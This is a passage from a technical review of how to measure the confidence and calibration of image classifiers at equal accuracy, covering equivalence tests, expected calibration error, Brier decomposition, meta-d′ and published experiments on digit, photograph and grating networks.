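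Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. This happens in large samples and is no reason to reject a match. A 0.3-point difference in accuracy is harmless if the researcher cares only about differences of 2 points or more.

No general rule sets the width of the margin, and Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to state their choice prominently and justify it. Here it is sensible to base the margin on the size of the confidence gap, because a 1-point difference in accuracy justifies a 1-point difference in average confidence. Webb and colleagues found a gap of about 5 points for digits. If the true accuracy difference is below 1 point, it leaves at least 4 of those points unexplained. A margin of 5 points would be useless, since a real difference in difficulty could then account for the whole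 gap. The researcher should fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one that the data satisfy.

### How many images a narrow margin needs

Lakens gives a formula for planning the test. If the true difference is zero, the number of images needed in each condition is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / (m / s)²

where s is the standard deviation of a single result, √(p(1 − p)). For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. At 55% accuracy, a margin of 2 points takes about 10,600 images per condition and a margin of 1 point takes about 42,400. The whole MNIST test set has 10,000.

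Using the same digits in both conditions brings these numbers down. A badly written 7 is then hard in both, so it adds little to the difference between them. Let b be the share of digits that the network gets right only in the strong version and c the share that it gets right only in the faint version. The accuracy difference is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N)

If b and c are both 10%, the standard error with 10,000 digits is 0.45 points instead of 0.70. Testing a 2-point margin then takes about 4,300 digits, and testing a 1-point margin takes about 17,000. The reduction is smaller if heavy noise makes success on the two versions nearly independent.

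Drawing new noise over the same digits helps only partly. Wang separates variation due to the choice of test items from variation between repeated answers to the same item, and repetition can average out only the second kind. The result still depends on which 10,000 digits are in the collection, however often the noise is redrawn.

Adding more networks has a similar limit. A hundred networks that each label 10,000 digits produce a million answers, but many of the networks probably mislabel the same digits. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 points for the accuracy in one condition. If all the networks made identical mistakes, the correct figure would still be 0.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related test items, which adjust to any degree of correlation between these extremes. Here, all the answers about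 one digit would form a cluster. Both research groups instead ran their tests on network averages, which shows how well the match should hold for newly trained networks on the same images, but not how well it would hold on new images.

### When strong noise hits the limits of the pixel scale

Webb and colleagues clipped every pixel after adding noise, setting values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping matters most for the digits, where the noise is as large as the pixel scale. If black is −1, white is 1, and the noise level is a standard deviation, as Kozyra and colleagues describe it, a fully inked pixel averages −0.46 before clipping in the faint digits and 0.08 in the strong ones. Clipping then affects 37% of such pixels in the faint digits and 62% in the strong ones. Webb and colleagues call the noise level a variance, so anyone repeating the experiment should check their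 code.

Before clipping, the high-strength condition has twice the signal and twice the noise of the faint one. After clipping, the average difference between ink and background is 0.30 in the faint digits and 0.40 in the strong ones, only 1.3 times as much. The spread of the inked pixels also grows by a factor of about 1.3. Because black pixels can only get brighter, the background's average rises from −0.61 to −0.37.

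Most of this does not apply to CIFAR-10. Under the same assumptions, its pixels stay so close to black that they almost never reach white, and clipping at black affects both conditions in the same proportion. The strong photographs are therefore statistically the same as the faint ones with each pixel's distance from black doubled.

Clipping changes the size and nature of the manipulation, but the accuracy match still holds because the search used clipped images. Researchers should therefore report the share of clipped pixels in each condition and measure signal and noise after clipping. Lower noise levels would reduce clipping. Since a network can take any number as input, researchers could also leave the values unclipped during both training and testing.

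### Equally accurate, differently wrong

A classifier can be equally accurate in two conditions but make different mistakes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's answers to clean and altered versions of each image. The answer can stay right, change from right to wrong, change from wrong to right, keep the same wrong label, or change to a different wrong label. Only changes between right and wrong affect the difference in accuracy, and they cancel if they are equally common in both directions. The same comparison works for faint and strong digits.

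Error consistency summarises part of this in one number, which measures how often the answers in the two conditions are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what their accuracies imply. At 55% accuracy in each condition, the answers would agree in this way on 50.5% of images if the mistakes were unrelated. If the actual figure is 80%, the consistency is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.60, where 1 means complete agreement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a significance test that simulates many pairs of unrelated classifiers with similar accuracies and counts how often they produce a value as extreme as the observed one.

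A different mix of mistakes doesn't undermine a comparison of average confidence, but it can undermine a comparison of metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose every strong digit has a 55% chance of being labeled correctly, while half the faint digits are certain to be labeled correctly and the other half have a 10% chance. A calibrated score averages 0.55 in both sets, but it can separate right answers from wrong ones only among the faint digits. That difference in sensitivity would not be evidence of a fault in the score. Accuracy for each class is also worth checking, because a network that labels most noisy images 8 will do very well on real 8s and badly on everything else, even if its overall accuracy is on target.

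*Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception*, an experiment on people, shows how average error can hide such differences. The average error in judging orientation was 11.3° for weak patterns and 10.8° for strong ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.085). But in a statistical model that separated imprecise answers from guesses, the guess rate was higher for the weak patterns. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model fitted the two conditions unequally well.

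### When the number of classes changes

A target of 55% accuracy is halfway between chance and a perfect score only when there are ten classes. Kozyra and colleagues kept the target at 55% while they varied the number of digit classes from two to ten to see how this affected the confidence gap. With two classes, chance is 50%, so a network at 55% is barely better than guessing.

In a simple model, the evidence for each class varies with a standard deviation of 1, the evidence for the right class is higher on average by s, and the network picks the class with the most evidence. An accuracy of 55% then requires an s of about 0.18 with two classes and about 1.6 with ten. The two-class digits must be far fainter or noisier to be as hard as the ten-class digits, so image quality changes along with the number of classes.

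Setting the target midway between chance and perfect accuracy (75% for two classes, 60% for five, 55% for ten) reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the same model, 75% accuracy with two classes requires an s of about 0.95, still well below 1.6. No single accuracy target keeps both difficulty and signal constant, so such an experiment should test several targets for each number of classes.

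## Measuring calibration within and across conditions

Once two sets of images are equally hard, the next step is to choose a measure that can show whether the confidence scores match accuracy in both, which several standard measures cannot do. The following example uses invented numbers, rather than data from a trained network, so that each measure can be tested on a known fault.

A network sorts images into two equally common classes. It computes a single evidence value x from each image and picks the class that matches the sign of x. In the low-strength condition, x has a mean of −0.5 for one class and +0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The high-strength condition doubles these values, giving means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 2. Both conditions have a d′ of 1 and an accuracy of 69.1%. The network's confidence score is sigmoid(|x|) in both conditions.

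Bayes' rule gives the score that the network ought to report. If the class means are −μ and +μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

P(right | x) = sigmoid(2μ|x| / σ²)

In the low-strength condition 2μ/σ² equals 1, so the network's scores are exactly right. In the high-strength condition it equals 0.5, so the right score is sigmoid(|x|/2) and the network is overconfident about every answer. For example, an answer with |x| = 1.5 gets a score of 0.82 in both conditions, but its chance of being right is 82% in the low-strength condition and 68% in the high-strength one. Mean confidence is 69.1% in the low-strength condition and 79.6% in the high-strength one, a gap of 10.5 points at identical accuracy.

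### What a fixed threshold does

Suppose a user accepts the network's answer only when |x| is above 1.5 (a score above 0.82) and has a person check the rest.

| Out of 1,000 images | Low strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 181 | 507 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 87% | 79% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 23 | 106 |

Every accepted answer has a score above 0.82, so the user would expect more than 82% of them to be right, but in the high-strength condition only 79% are. A user who had tested the threshold on faint images would accept more than four times as many mistakes on strong ones, even though the network is equally accurate on both.

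### Measures that miss the fault

Accuracy and d′ don't use the confidence scores at all, so they cannot reveal the problem. It is less obvious that measures of metacognitive sensitivity miss it too. These start from two rates, which depend on a cut-off h for calling confidence high:

type-2 hit rate = P(confidence ≥ h | answer right)

type-2 false alarm rate = P(confidence ≥ h | answer wrong)

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the type-2 ROC curve, and the area under it is the type-2 AUROC. With a cut-off of 0.82, the hit and false alarm rates are 23% and 7% in the low-strength condition, and 58% and 34% in the high-strength one. Lowering the cut-off to 0.68 in the low-strength condition would also give 58% and 34%. The two conditions have the same curve, so the area is 0.66 in both.

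Meta-d′ expresses the type-2 ROC curve in units of d′. It is the d′ at which an ideal observer, who bases confidence on the same evidence as the answer, would produce the observed curve. In the illustration, meta-d′ and d′ are both 1 in each condition, which would normally count as a perfect result.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores within a condition, and raising all the high-strength scores leaves that order unchanged. Computing the AUROC on the two conditions together helps little, since it falls only from 0.66 to 0.65. *How to measure metacognition* distinguishes metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from metacognitive bias, which is over- or underconfidence. The problem here is a bias that differs between conditions.

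### How pooling can hide a mismatch

Pooling the images can make errors in the two conditions cancel out, as with the strong and faint digits. If the network's confidence is instead sigmoid(0.69|x|), it averages 64% in the low-strength condition and 74% in the high-strength one. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, the overall mean is 69%, which matches the accuracy.

The errors can even cancel at every score. Suppose an engineer replaces each score with the share of pooled answers at that score that were right. Pooled calibration is then perfect by construction, but mean confidence is still 65% in one condition and 73% in the other. An answer with |x| = 1.5 gets a score of 0.75, although its chance of being right is 82% or 68%, depending on the condition. The scores are correct only for an even mix of the two kinds of image. If nine images in ten were strong, the network would be about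 3 points overconfident overall.

The confidence gap reveals the mismatch in all three versions of the network. If the accuracies differ slightly, subtracting them gives a fairer figure:

adjusted gap = (mean confidence − accuracy) in the high-strength condition − (mean confidence − accuracy) in the low-strength condition

A calibration curve for each condition gives more detail by plotting the share of right answers against the confidence score. A calibrated network's curve follows the diagonal. The original network's curve does so in the low-strength condition, but in the high-strength condition it lies below the diagonal, and answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 81% of the time. The curve can also reveal errors that cancel out in a condition's mean, such as overconfidence at high scores and underconfidence at low ones.

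### Expected calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses a calibration curve into one number. The usual method sorts the answers into bins by their confidence scores and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With unlimited data and very narrow bins, the original network's ECE is 0 in the low-strength condition and 10.5 points in the high-strength one. Pooling the two gives 5.2 points, which looks like mild overconfidence everywhere. For the version with mean confidences of 64% and 74%, the ECE is about 5 points in each condition but only about 2 points in the pool.

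On a finite test set, ECE has two biases that work in opposite directions. Wide bins make it too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Chance makes it too high, because the accuracy in a bin almost never equals the mean confidence exactly, and the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive error. The perfectly calibrated network in the illustration would have an average ECE of about 4 points with 1,000 low-strength images in 15 equally filled bins, and about 1.4 points with 10,000 images. An ECE of 4 points on a small test set may therefore come from chance alone. To estimate the ECE that chance would produce for a real network, one can simulate right-or-wrong outcomes using the network's own scores as the probabilities, then compute their ECE.

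The confidence gap does not have this problem. If we replace the absolute difference in each bin with confidence minus accuracy, the formula reduces to overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, which does not depend on the bins.

A recent alternative does without bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, divide the answers into five parts. For each part, they use the other four to fit a function g that converts a score c into an estimate of the real chance of being right. They then apply it to the part they held out:

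calibration error ≈ average of sign(g(c) − c) × (t − c)

where t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 70% of the time. If g correctly gives a value below 0.8, the sign is −1, and these answers contribute 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on average, which is the true error. If g wrongly gives a value above 0.8, they contribute −0.1. A poor g can therefore only lower the estimate on average, so the method tends to understate miscalibration rather than invent it. Berta and colleagues also split the total into overconfidence and underconfidence, which ordinary ECE does not distinguish.

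They tested the estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial labels for which the true calibration error was known. Versions of their held-out method overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that fit and evaluate on the same answers. Ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins was still about as accurate as the default version of V-ECE. Equally filled bins are therefore reasonable for describing a network's calibration errors, while the held-out estimate is better evidence that the network is miscalibrated at all. The ranking of methods may differ for noisy images, because these classifiers used tabular data and many were already well calibrated.

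*h-calibration* (2025) also evaluates confidence in the predicted label with several estimators, using equal-width and equal-mass bins, a bias-corrected version and several measures based on smoothing. It leaves out maximum calibration error, the largest error in any one bin, because that value can be based on very few predictions and depends heavily on where the bins fall.

No calibration measure is enough by itself, so a test of calibration also needs a measure of sensitivity. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that binned measures are zero for a predictor that gives every input the same score, equal to its average performance. In the illustration, a network that always reported 0.69 would have no confidence gap and perfect calibration in both conditions, but its scores would be useless for finding mistakes, with a type-2 AUROC of 0.5.

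### The Brier score and grouping loss

The Brier score combines both concerns. It is the average squared distance between the confidence score c and the outcome t:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − tᵢ)²

A lower score is better, but even a perfectly calibrated network usually doesn't reach zero. In the illustration, the score is 0.199 in the low-strength condition, where every confidence score matches accuracy, and 0.212 in the high-strength condition. The difference of 0.013 is easy to overlook, even though mean confidence in the high-strength condition is off by more than 10 percentage points.

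The size of a Brier score is hard to interpret because it mixes a network's errors with uncertainty that no network could remove. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that separates them:

E(c − t)² = E(c − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

C is the share of answers with a given score that are right. Q is the probability that a particular answer is right given everything relevant about it, which in the illustration means its evidence and its condition. The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when answers with different chances of being right get the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated cancer test that assigns a 60% risk to a group of people. Some could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and others to a subgroup in which only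 20% do.

Image strength can create exactly this kind of subgroup. For the pooled images in the illustration, the decomposition gives:

| Score that the network reports | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(\|x\|) | 0.0041 | 0.0023 | 0.1990 | 0.2054 |
| Corrected on the pooled images | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.1990 | 0.2013 |
| Corrected within each condition | 0 | 0 | 0.1990 | 0.1990 |

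The pooled correction removes all of the calibration loss and none of the grouping loss. The grouping loss of 0.0023 is a squared quantity with a square root of 0.048, so the scores are typically off by about 5 percentage points.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same thing in real classifiers when they tested 15 vision networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 unusual renditions of objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. After they recalibrated one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, its overall calibration curve was good, but it was still strongly overconfident about some groups of images and underconfident about others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so testing only on familiar images could miss the problem.

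They had to search for the groups, so they used a decision tree to split answers with similar scores by the network's internal features, separating frequently right answers from frequently wrong ones. They built the tree on half of the images and measured the difference in accuracy on the other half, because a tree can always find some difference by chance in the images used to build it. A test at equal accuracy needs no tree because the groups are known in advance. One can compare the accuracy of low-strength and high-strength answers that have the same score. This gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because accuracy may also vary among answers with the same score within each condition. The bins also need to be narrow, since mixing answers with different scores in one bin would inflate the estimate.

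The main measures give these results for the original network in the illustration:

| Measure | Low strength | High strength | Reveals the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 69.1% | No |
| d′ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 | No |
| Meta-d′ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Mean confidence | 69.1% | 79.6% | Yes |
| Calibration error | 0 | 10.5 points | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.199 | 0.212 | Yes, but only faintly |

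### Requiring calibration on several sets at once

Computer scientists who study fairness have a general name for the stricter requirement. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a predictor is calibrated on a set S if, for each value v that it outputs, the members of S with that value have an average true probability close to v:

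|v − average of pᵢ over the members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

where pᵢ is the true probability for member i and α is the tolerance. Multicalibration requires this for every set in a chosen family, and the sets may overlap. (The definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of a set's members, because some values may be too rare to check.)

Calibration within conditions is multicalibration over two sets, the low-strength and the high-strength images. The network that an engineer corrected on the pooled images is not multicalibrated at a tolerance of 5 points, because its score of 0.75 for answers with |x| = 1.5 is about 7 points too low in one condition and about 7 points too high in the other.

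A larger family makes the test stricter. It could include every digit class in each condition, which would reveal, for example, if a network were overconfident only about strong 8s. But each additional set leaves fewer images per comparison. If each condition has 10,000 digits, each class has about 1,000, or 67 per bin with 15 bins. At that sample size, a perfectly calibrated network in the illustration had an ECE of 4 points. It therefore makes sense to choose a few sets beforehand, starting with the conditions themselves.

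Fairness researchers also use a criterion called balance, which compares average predictions only among cases with the same outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather forecast to show why balance can conflict with calibration. On each of ten days, a forecaster gives a 0.8 probability of rain in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are calibrated and as good as one could hope for, but they fail balance because the average forecast on dry days was 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second.

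Comparing confidence only on right answers can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, every strong digit has a 55% chance of getting the right label, while half the faint digits have a 100% chance and the other half have a 10% chance. Calibrated scores average 0.55 in both conditions, but among right answers alone they average 0.55 for the strong digits and 0.92 for the faint ones. The confidence gap therefore has to be calculated from all answers, right and wrong.

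### Choosing a measure of metacognitive sensitivity

Type-2 AUROC is easy to compute, works with any number of classes and does not depend on whether confidence is generally high or low. Its main weakness, according to *The future of metacognition research*, is that it changes with task performance. In the illustration, an ideal observer's AUROC rises from 0.66 at a d′ of 1 to 0.80 at a d′ of 2, only because the evidence is better.

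Researchers usually deal with this by dividing meta-d′ by d′, which gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer. The 2025 comparison *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no measure that clearly outperformed the M-ratio. Three others did about as well, and most of the rest depended strongly on task performance. The paper also recommends using one of the three, meta-noise, alongside the M-ratio, because general over- or underconfidence affects the two measures in opposite directions.

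*Measuring metacognitive performance* found that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance, and that people's M-ratios are poorly reproducible when they complete the usual number of trials. The difference between meta-d′ and d′ depends much more on performance, so it is a bad substitute. Low reproducibility should matter less for networks, which can label tens of thousands of images.

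When accuracy is equal across conditions, meta-d′'s correction for performance is mostly unnecessary, so type-2 AUROC is the simpler choice. Type-2 AUROC also suits ten classes better, because meta-d′ assumes a two-class task. Meta-d′ also assumes normally distributed evidence, an assumption that a network's confidence scores may violate. Webb and colleagues found slightly negative values in one simulation, which they attribute to this violation.

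That simulation also shows why sensitivity is worth measuring. To imitate damage to the visual cortex, Webb and colleagues shrank the activations in a trained network's first layer to 1% of their normal size. The network could still classify many images correctly, but its meta-d′ fell to about zero, meaning its confidence scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Mean confidence would have shown only that the scores were lower overall.

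### When d′ rises and meta-d′ falls

A separate test checks for a mismatch in sensitivity rather than in average confidence, and accuracy varies by design. Maniscalco, Peters and Lau (2016) derived this test in *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation* from the positive-evidence rule, under which confidence depends only on evidence for the chosen answer.

Their participants saw two patches of visual noise for 33 milliseconds, one on the left and one on the right. One patch contained a grating, and participants reported which side it was on and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When the grating was on one side (the fixed class), it always had the same strength relative to the noise. When it was on the other side (the variable class), it had one of five strengths, from half to one and a half times the fixed strength.

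Raising the strength of the variable class makes the two classes easier to tell apart, so d′ rises. People still sometimes answer "fixed" when the grating belonged to the variable class. The stronger the grating, the more evidence for "fixed" is needed to outweigh the evidence for "variable", so the remaining mistakes have unusually strong evidence for the wrong answer. Someone who follows the positive-evidence rule will be confident in those answers.

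Suppose the evidence for each class varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when that class is absent. When the class is present, the mean is 1 for the fixed class and rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for the variable class, which raises d′ from 1.1 to 1.8. The average evidence for "fixed" stays at 1.29 on correct "fixed" answers but rises from 0.73 to 1.11 on wrong ones. Confidence based on that evidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones less well, even though performance improves. If confidence depended instead on the difference between the evidence for the two classes, meta-d′ would equal d′ and rise with it.

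To test this, Maniscalco and colleagues computed meta-d′ separately for each answer. Meta-d′ rose with d′ for "variable" answers and fell for "fixed" ones, so the two lines crossed. The interaction was significant (p = 0.001), but the analysis included only four people, each of whom completed about 4,000 trials. All four showed the crossover, but the interaction was significant at the 5% level for only two when each person was tested separately.

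A second experiment, with four more people, replaced confidence ratings with bets of 1 to 4 points and gave feedback after every trial. The crossover disappeared in two of the four participants. Maniscalco and colleagues conclude that ignoring contrary evidence may be a habit rather than a fixed biological limit. But they found no sign of gradual improvement. Overall meta-d′ already roughly equalled d′ in the first quarter of the first session, so the bets themselves may have changed how people judged their answers.

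Webb and colleagues repeated the test with 100 digit networks, each trained on two randomly chosen digits. They showed one digit at a contrast of 0.36 and the other at contrasts of 0.05, 0.16, 0.36, 0.58 and 0.81, which they chose to reproduce the human d′ values. The noise level was 2 throughout. As in people, meta-d′ fell for one answer and rose for the other. They added random noise to the networks' confidence to match the human results more closely, but the crossover also appeared without it. One weakness is that the lowest contrast was below the training range, which started at 0.1.

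*Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* gives a more mixed picture. Each of its three network designs produced the crossover in two of the three grating tasks:

| Task | Four-layer network | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two superimposed gratings | No | Yes | Yes |
| One grating | Yes | No | No |

Shekhar and Rahnev have no explanation for the exceptions. They suggest that the crossover is more sensitive than the confidence gap to the details of the images and the network. The four-layer network had a confidence gap for superimposed gratings but no crossover, so neither test can replace the other.

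The crossover is not proof of the positive-evidence rule, even though the rule predicted it. Shekhar and Rahnev's networks derive the answer and the confidence from the same output value, without a step that discards contrary evidence. Unequal variability between classes can also produce the crossover. Suppose the fixed class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the variable class's mean rises from 1 to 3 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2. The network's wrong "fixed" answers become rarer, but they lie further from zero on average (0.88 instead of 0.53) and so get higher confidence. The average distance for correct "fixed" answers stays at 1.29. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* reproduced the human crossover in another way, with a model of a decision-making circuit.

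### What to report

A report on confidence at equal accuracy should contain:

- the accuracy of each network in each condition, with the equivalence margin and a confidence interval for the difference;
- mean confidence in each condition and the gap between them, with a confidence interval and an adjustment for any remaining difference in accuracy;
- a separate calibration curve for each condition, with the distribution of scores above it, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) recommends in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, so that readers can see which points rest on few answers;
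- the calibration error in each condition and its direction, with the estimator, the number of bins and the value that a perfectly calibrated network would get on a test set of that size;
- type-2 AUROC in each condition, plus the M-ratio if the task has two classes and accuracy varies;
- the share of answers accepted at one fixed threshold in each condition, and the share of those that are right.

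## What trained classifiers report at equal accuracy

In tests so far, image classifiers with ordinary training have had higher average confidence on strong images than on faint ones they classify equally accurately. The best-documented gap, from Webb and colleagues' digit experiment, is small. Mean confidence was 0.05 higher for strong digits in heavy noise than for the faint digits, with a standard error of 0.004 across 100 networks trained from different random starting weights.

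The gap was in the same direction for the CIFAR-10 photographs, although their encoder was much deeper and of a different design. In the grating task, where the networks could decline to answer, they declined less often in the high-strength condition. But refusal rates may exaggerate the underlying difference. With accuracy matched at 75% and an opt-out reward of up to 0.75, answering and declining may have had nearly the same expected reward for an average test image. A small shift in the network's estimate of its chance of being correct could then turn many refusals into answers.

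Webb and colleagues found the same pattern with superimposed pictures, even though the networks had not trained on anything like them. Confidence was higher for digits and photographs, and refusals were rarer for gratings.

In networks trained on two classes of digit, Webb and colleagues also found the gap in the classification head's probability for the chosen digit, so the gap does not depend on having a confidence head.

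### Why a tiny p-value does not mean a large gap

For the digits in noise, the p-value for the confidence gap was 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰. That looks like evidence of an enormous effect, but the p-value comes from a t statistic:

t = mean gap / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the gap from one network to the next and n is the number of networks. With 100 networks, a standard error of 0.004 implies an s of about 0.04, and t comes to about 12. If the gap and its spread stayed the same, ten networks would give a p-value of about 0.005 and 400 networks one below 10⁻⁷⁰. Anyone with enough computing time can therefore shrink the p-value without changing the gap.

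The last column of this table shows the mean gap divided by s, which removes the influence of n. These values are calculated from the p-values that Webb and colleagues report.

| Images | What they compared | p-value | Mean difference divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in noise | Confidence | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2 |
| Photographs in noise | Confidence | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 2.9 |
| Gratings in noise | Refusals | 4.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2 |
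| Superimposed digits | Confidence | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 6.6 |
| Superimposed photographs | Confidence | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 2.8 |
| Superimposed gratings | Refusals | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7 |

A value of 1.2 means that most digit networks had a gap, but about one in eight had none or a reversed one, if the gaps follow a normal curve. Some of this variation may come from small accuracy mismatches, because all 100 networks shared the same two contrasts. A value of 6.6 means that practically every network had a gap. Neither value gives the size of the gap in percentage points. The p-value for photographs in noise is about 30 orders of magnitude smaller than the one for digits, but a gap of only 2 points could produce it if the gap hardly varied between networks.

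With a gap of 0.05, a network whose scores matched accuracy over both conditions combined would be about 2.5 points overconfident on the strong digits and 2.5 points underconfident on the faint ones. An ordinary calibration check would easily miss this, since even a perfectly calibrated network can have an ECE of about 4 points by chance on 1,000 images. However, errors at particular scores may be larger than the error in the mean score.

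Kozyra and colleagues replicated the digit result in 2026, using the published code. At 55% accuracy, confidence was again higher in the high-strength condition (t = 18.6 with 217 degrees of freedom, over networks with two to ten digit classes). The test covered 218 networks, and the mean gap was about 1.3 times s, close to the original 1.2. The original result was therefore not a chance product of one batch of training runs. The replication adds little about other kinds of classifier, however, because it used the same network design and the same collection of digits.

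### Networks without a confidence head

Shekhar and Rahnev tested networks that had no training in confidence, using the larger of the two class probabilities as the confidence score. They trained 25 copies each of a four-layer network, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on each grating task. The four-layer network started from random weights, while VGG-19 and ResNet-50 started from weights learned on ImageNet. Training only a new output layer left these two deeper networks at about 60% accuracy, so Shekhar and Rahnev also retrained some of the upper layers. All the networks then reached at least 89% accuracy on ordinary gratings, and harder test settings lowered this to about 70%.

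Mean confidence differed across the three strength levels in all nine combinations of task and design, and was always higher at the highest level than at the lowest. The table gives the F statistic for confidence, which compares the variation between strength levels with the remaining variation. F would be around 1 if strength made no difference.

| Task | Four-layer network | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
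|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gratings | 36.3 | 85.6 | 20.8 |
| Two superimposed gratings | 189.8 | 155.5 | 175.4 |
| One grating | 51.8 | 39.2 | 19.9 |

These values also depend on the number of networks. Once each network's average is subtracted, strength accounts for about 45% of the remaining variation in mean confidence at the lowest F in the table and about 89% at the highest. These percentages assume 48 error degrees of freedom, the number implied by 25 networks and three levels. Superimposed gratings gave the most consistent differences in all three designs, as superimposed digits did for Webb and colleagues.

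Most of these networks were also overconfident. Mean confidence was 0.968 for the four-layer network, 0.964 for VGG-19 and 0.982 for ResNet-50, which is 26 to 28 percentage points above their accuracy of about 0.70. The scores still carried some information, since they were higher for right answers than for wrong ones at every strength level.

This overconfidence is separate from the confidence gap, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the gap unchanged. But it limits how large the measured gap can be, because no score can exceed 1. If the three means above weight all strength levels equally, the average gap between the lowest and highest levels can be at most about 10 points for the four-layer network, 11 for VGG-19 and 5 for ResNet-50. The sigmoid function also flattens near 1. Logits of 3 and 4 give scores of 0.95 and 0.98, which are 3 points apart, but dividing both logits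 by four gives 0.68 and 0.73, which are 5 points apart. Comparing the raw gaps of two networks is therefore misleading if one is much more overconfident. In these experiments the gap remained after temperature scaling had removed most of the overconfidence, so overconfidence alone does not explain it.

### The colour task, where people and networks differ

Boldt and colleagues found that people become less confident when a display of coloured shapes has both a stronger average colour and more scatter. To see whether networks do the same, Shekhar and Rahnev built a similar task. Each image contained eight coloured circles, and the network had to judge whether their average colour was more red or more blue. They increased the strength of the average colour and the scatter together over three levels, and searched for settings that gave about 70% accuracy.

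In all three network designs, confidence was higher at the highest level than at the lowest. The F statistics for confidence were 152.5 for the four-layer network, 57.7 for VGG-19 and 68.7 for ResNet-50. Accuracy did not differ detectably between levels (p = 0.47, 0.74 and 0.86, respectively).

One possible reason is that people discount extreme items when they average, while these networks do not. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest building this discounting into a network to see whether its confidence then falls as people's does. They caution that the mismatch may come from some other difference in how people and networks process images. The two experiments also differed in difficulty, with people right on about 85% to 88% of trials and the networks on 70%. The four-layer network needed average colours within 0.01 of neutral purple, on a scale from 0 (red) to 1 (blue), so its displays were very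 different from those used for the deeper networks.

People's confidence also falls as strength increases for moving dots, but the experimenters could not test these because the networks accept only still images. In all twelve combinations of task and design tested so far, the networks' gap has the same direction, including the three where people's confidence goes the other way. Human confidence is therefore a poor guide to which images will make a classifier overconfident.

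### Vision transformers and vision-language models

VGG-19 and ResNet-50 date from 2014 and 2015. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Nobody seems to have published a test of vision transformers' confidence at equal accuracy. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence* (2026), a study of how simple networks represent the tilt of a grating, suggests that more complex networks, including vision transformers, would represent tilt in much the same way. That is a guess about a very simple image feature, and it doesn't show how confident a transformer would be on strong and faint photographs.

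There is more evidence on vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave such models simple two-choice tasks, such as picking the patch with the higher contrast. They tested Qwen 2.5, two versions of Gemma and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3. They measured confidence as the absolute difference between the two answers' logits.

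The study varied the task from ambiguous to easy rather than equalising accuracy. It used many images at each level, with different random noise and slightly different positions. Among images of the same nominal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference were more often right. In nearly every combination of model and task, the logit difference also grew with signal strength on right answers and shrank on wrong ones. One would expect this pattern if wrong answers on easy images come from evidence that only just crosses the decision boundary.

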